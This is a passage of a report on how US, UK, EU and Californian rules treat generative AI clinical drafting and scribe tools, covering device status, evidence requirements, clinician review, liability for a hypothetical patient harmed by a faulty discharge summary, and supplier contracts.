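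The 2026 guidance is more permissive about software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 version, only software that offered a list of options could qualify for the exclusion. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports critics' complaint that this forced developers to invent alternatives even where guidelines recommended only one treatment. The FDA now intends to use "enforcement discretion" for such tools, meaning it won't enforce device requirements against them. According to AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, this applies when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. Enforcement discretion is weaker protection than the exclusion because the FDA can change its policy without a vote in Congress.

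AGG also gives an example of how a small change can bring a product under device regulation. Software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from established data, such as blood pressure and smoking history, can fall outside that regulation. It becomes a regulated device if the maker adds unvalidated inputs or has it predict an imminent event.

The FDA example closest to the discharge tool is software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA may use enforcement discretion for this software too if a health professional is in the loop. The software must not analyse the scan itself, and its recommendation must draw on well-understood and accepted sources.

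The decision-support exclusion covers only software for professionals, so it doesn't apply to an insulin adviser for patients. Products that give general wellness advice may still avoid review. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said the feature didn't need an FDA submission.

### Device status in Britain

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 govern medical devices in Britain. On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which explains how the regulations apply to ambient scribes and similar tools. Under this guidance, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which the MHRA determines from the manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising. Using a language model does not by itself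 make a product a medical device or prevent it from being one. The table summarises most of the MHRA's nine examples.

| What the tool does | Does a clinician review the output? | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a visit | Yes | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary from the record | Yes | No |
| Suggests billing or clinical codes for conditions named in the visit | Yes | No |
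| Summarises a visit and offers "generated insights" on diagnosis or treatment | Yes | Yes |
| Only summarises a visit, but the maker claims it guides diagnosis and improves outcomes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafts a report and suggests diagnoses | Yes | Yes |
| Saves its notes and orders follow-up tests by itself | No | Yes |

The hypothetical hospital's tool fits the second row because it presents information already in the record and a doctor reviews each draft. The list of recommended scans beside the draft shouldn't change this, because the software takes the recommendations from radiologists' reports rather than making its own. Adding a box where doctors could ask whether to restart methotrexate would probably move the tool out of that row.

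A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't exempt a product from the rules if its manufacturer makes medical claims elsewhere. The MHRA accepts that a generative tool may sometimes produce text outside its intended purpose, and this alone doesn't change that purpose. The false sentence about Mrs Ellis's kidneys therefore wouldn't make the drafting tool a medical device. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reduce the risk of fabrication through design before they turn to warnings, but guidance doesn't create an enforceable duty to do so.

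If a tool is a device, its class determines who checks it. Software that provides a diagnosis, or decisive information for one, is in class IIa, and an independent approved body has to certify it. Most other software devices are in class I and don't need this certification.

### How a promise of review lowers the burden of evidence

In all the MHRA's examples of tools that fall outside device law, a clinician checks the output. Review isn't enough on its own, since tools that suggest diagnoses are devices even with review. It's unclear whether review is necessary, because the only unreviewed tool among the examples also orders tests. The MHRA doesn't say whether a scribe that only saves its summaries unread would be a device. Still, the safest way for a supplier to avoid device regulation is to promise review and make no medical claims, and the supplier doesn't have to show that reviewers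 catch any errors.

Under the rule about claims, two companies could sell identical AI scribes, and only the one that advertised better patient outcomes would have to meet device law. This protects buyers from unsupported claims, but it also gives suppliers a reason not to study outcomes, because they couldn't advertise a good result without having to meet device law.

Doctors have objected strongly to the guidance. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that critics think it endangers patients and relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. The Royal College of Physicians argues that these tools do more than transcribe, because they identify, interpret and prioritise information. It also points out that suppliers previously had to register a scribe as a class I device to join the NHS's list of self-certified products.

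The RCP's description of the software is right, because leaving a lung nodule out of a summary is a clinical judgement, whatever the tool's maker intended. However, registration under the old arrangement gave hospitals less assurance than it might suggest, since a class I device needs no certificate from an approved body. The MHRA tells health services to consider what information and practices they need to use tools outside device law safely, and doesn't claim that these tools are safe. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* promises further guidance. NHS standards require hospitals to keep a hazard log whether or not a tool is a medical device. Hospitals therefore have to obtain the evidence themselves, by running their own tests or by requiring tests in the contract.

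### The evidence the FDA is considering

US practice offers few precedents for generative products that count as devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them by comparison with a device already on sale. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the agency considers an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. The law firm Crowell & Moring compares the first phase, benchmarking, to board exams and the second, clinical confirmation, to supervised practice.

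Benchmarking would put the product through large numbers of tests without patients. Innolitics counts ten elements, covering safety, clinical skill, performance in new settings and the behaviour of systems that act autonomously. The tests would apply to the product as hospitals would use it, with its prompts, retrieval and rules, rather than just to the underlying model. Clinical confirmation has five approaches of increasing rigour, starting with tests on past cases and silent testing. The FDA could ask for more of this evidence as a product's risk rises, but it hasn't said how much each level of risk would require, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026).

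The comparison with doctors is limited because exams are less informative about language models. Doctors who can answer hard questions can usually handle easier ones, but language models are less consistent. Zhao and colleagues found that systems with near-perfect exam scores did much worse on real laboratory reports. Clinical confirmation would therefore have to provide more of the evidence of competence for software than supervised practice does for a newly qualified doctor.

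The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). This is the most consequential proposal. It makes sense for harms too rare to measure in a trial, but it would not justify skipping a few weeks of silent testing.

The FDA also suggests that companies that build general models could give it confidential details in a "device master file". A device maker could then refer to the file without seeing those details. Filing one wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The FDA might learn from such a file that a model had changed, but a hospital would learn of the change only if its supplier told it.

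These ideas have no legal force, and the FDA leaves open whether it would need new powers to carry them out. The paper asks 26 questions, and the agency took comments until 19 October 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to count clinicians' checks in its risk ratings. If the FDA agreed, and linked evidence to risk as the agency suggests, a US device maker could have to supply less evidence if it promised that clinicians would review the device's output. The agency could limit this by giving credit only for the share of errors that clinicians catch in the maker's measurements.

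In a submission to the FDA that predates the paper, the American Hospital Association asked for monitoring requirements that vary with risk, and for incident reports that can capture problems specific to AI, such as a mismatch between training data and actual patients. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* quotes the association as saying that current reporting tools don't adequately cover hallucination and changes in performance over time.

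### Britain's 44 recommendations

Britain has gone further towards changing its rules. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group that advises the MHRA, published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that the response does not immediately change the law.

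One recommendation is staged authorisation, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new product would first go to health services that can show they are ready for it. These services would use extra risk controls while they gathered the evidence for full authorisation, according to HTN. An important question, as in Utah's pilot, is whether a product moves up because of its results or because time has passed.

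The Commission also wants pre-agreed change plans for software that developers update often. A developer would describe its planned changes and their limits in its first application, and could then make those changes without applying again. US law already allows this, and UpDoc's clearance includes such a plan. The MHRA intends to publish draft guidance by December 2026.

After launch, makers would report on performance more regularly and disclose any decline. HTN reports that the Commission also proposes stronger enforcement, including financial penalties. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* predicts a heavier burden for organisations that use AI too, as they would have to collect performance data and act on it. Recommendation 28 calls for contracts that clearly divide duties between makers and health services, including responsibility for providing each risk control.

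It is uncertain whether the reforms will bring drafting tools back under device law. The MHRA plans to consult by spring 2027 on which software counts as a device. Burges Salmon reports that the proposals include exemptions for some products and a broader test of intended purpose that would consider a product's functions, design and context. The exemptions could confirm that discharge drafters fall outside device law, but the broader test could bring some of them under it. The Commission also favours regulating each function separately, according to techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*. Under that approach, a scribe's diagnosis feature could count as a device even if its summaries did not.

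Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) explains that the government would change the definitions through secondary legislation after the consultation. A separate health bill contains a power to create a licensing system for devices. The MHRA could then license products directly instead of leaving this to approved bodies, but Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the details would come in later regulations.

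### European and Californian rules on oversight

The European device law, Regulation 2017/745, is stricter than Britain's about software that informs treatment. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and it is class III if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. The regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, so a supplier to hospitals in both Belfast and Manchester may have to classify the same product twice.

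The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

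Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it does not set the share of errors that reviewers must catch. Because the article requires oversight to be effective, a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that it works. A supplier could reply that it is enough for its screen to let a doctor see the source and change the text. The regulator's position could require much more testing than the supplier's.

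These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The boundaries of the high-risk category are still disputed. Arnold & Porter reports that the trade body MedTech Europe fears legal uncertainty for devices that combine fixed rules with AI, as many of the safer products do.

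California's AB 3030 has been in force since January 2025 and applies to clinics and hospitals, whether or not their software counts as a medical device. If they use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, the message must carry a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. They don't need the notice if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. Messages about appointments or bills don't need one either.

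The exemption makes sense if a reviewed message is really the clinician's own. But the law sets no standard for the review, and physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues missed most of the errors in such messages. A patient could therefore receive a faulty message without a notice suggesting extra caution, because a nurse had read it. A clinic can avoid this by including the notice in every message.

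### The doctor who signed

Suppose Mrs Ellis's doctor signs the draft, her GP follows it, and daily methotrexate destroys her bone marrow. A court can't hold the software responsible. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. Her family might instead have claims against the hospital, the supplier, the GP's practice and the pharmacy.

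One argument for holding the signing doctor responsible is that the doctor had treated Mrs Ellis, had her record and could have rejected the draft. Doctors already answer for letters that a secretary types or a junior colleague drafts. A named signatory also gives patients someone to question. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, told Healthcare Management that patients want AI to support clinicians and want clear accountability if something goes wrong. A doctor who expects to answer for the summary may also read it more carefully.

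Lawton and colleagues made the main objection in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). A clinician can absorb legal blame for other people's decisions, much as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. Mrs Ellis's doctor didn't choose the tool, can't inspect the model and didn't set the three minutes that the hospital allows for each check. The hospital's figures strengthen this objection. If its doctors catch the 80% of serious errors that it plans for, 10 a year will still reach GPs. The hospital accepted that number before it switched the tool on, although it can't know which doctors will sign the summaries that contain those errors.

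Blaming the doctor could also leave the patient without compensation. In English law, a doctor generally isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would accept what the doctor did and that view is logical. A doctor who signs "once a day" for methotrexate has missed a notorious mistake, and a court would probably find that negligent. The missing nodule is less clear. Clinicians overlook omissions so often that the hospital's lawyers could argue a careful doctor might have missed it. Mrs Ellis might then do better to argue that the hospital was negligent in using the tool without measuring how many errors its doctors catch. Published catch rates make it harder for a hospital to claim it couldn't have foreseen the problem.

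A hospital usually pays for negligence by the doctors it employs, but the doctor still faces the complaint and possibly a professional investigation, and so may still fear blame. techUK told the MHRA that fragmented liability creates a "pervasive fear environment". The Commission likewise warned against making clinicians excessively fearful. According to Mondaq, it received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group considered the legal framework insufficient or full of significant gaps.

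The strongest position is that each party should be responsible for what it controls. Doctors should answer for the checks that their schedule and the tool's screen allow them to make, hospitals for the schedule, the staffing and the decision to use the tool, and suppliers for the model and its updates. The Commission recommends something similar, with clear duties for each party throughout a product's life. The government has promised to set up a working group to clarify those duties and, according to Gowling WLG, to work with the Patient Safety Commissioner on redress for patients, but neither promise changes who can currently sue whom.

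### What a contract can shift

A contract between the hospital and its supplier can decide which of them bears a loss, but it can't remove the rights of Mrs Ellis, who never signed it. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also prevents a supplier from using a contract or notice to exclude its liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence.

| Subject | What the contract can settle | What it can't change |
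|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Whether the supplier repays the hospital, and up to what sum | The patient's right to sue the hospital |
| Model updates | Advance notice, and the right to keep the old version during tests | The hospital's need to retest |
| Errors on the wards | Who reports them, to whom and how quickly | Any reporting duty that device law places on the maker |
| Clinician review | Which checks the supplier assumes, and what the screen must show | The professional duty of the doctor who signs |

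A supplier's promise to repay the hospital covers losses only up to the limit in the contract. If a court awards £1.5 million for an error that is entirely the supplier's fault, and the contract caps the supplier's payment at one year's fees of £100,000, the hospital or its insurer pays the other £1.4 million. A term that makes the hospital responsible for "appropriate clinical review" could reduce the supplier's share further, because nearly every released error is also one that a reviewer missed. The contract should therefore state the error rate that the supplier guarantees for drafts and the share of errors that the safety case assumes reviewers will catch. Then, if the drafts contain more errors than promised, the supplier can't attribute the whole loss to the doctors.

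Product liability law could give patients a more direct claim against suppliers. Patients would have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the supplier was negligent. It is uncertain whether software on its own counts as a product under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient in Ireland could then have a claim against the maker of a faulty drafting tool that a patient in Britain might not have.
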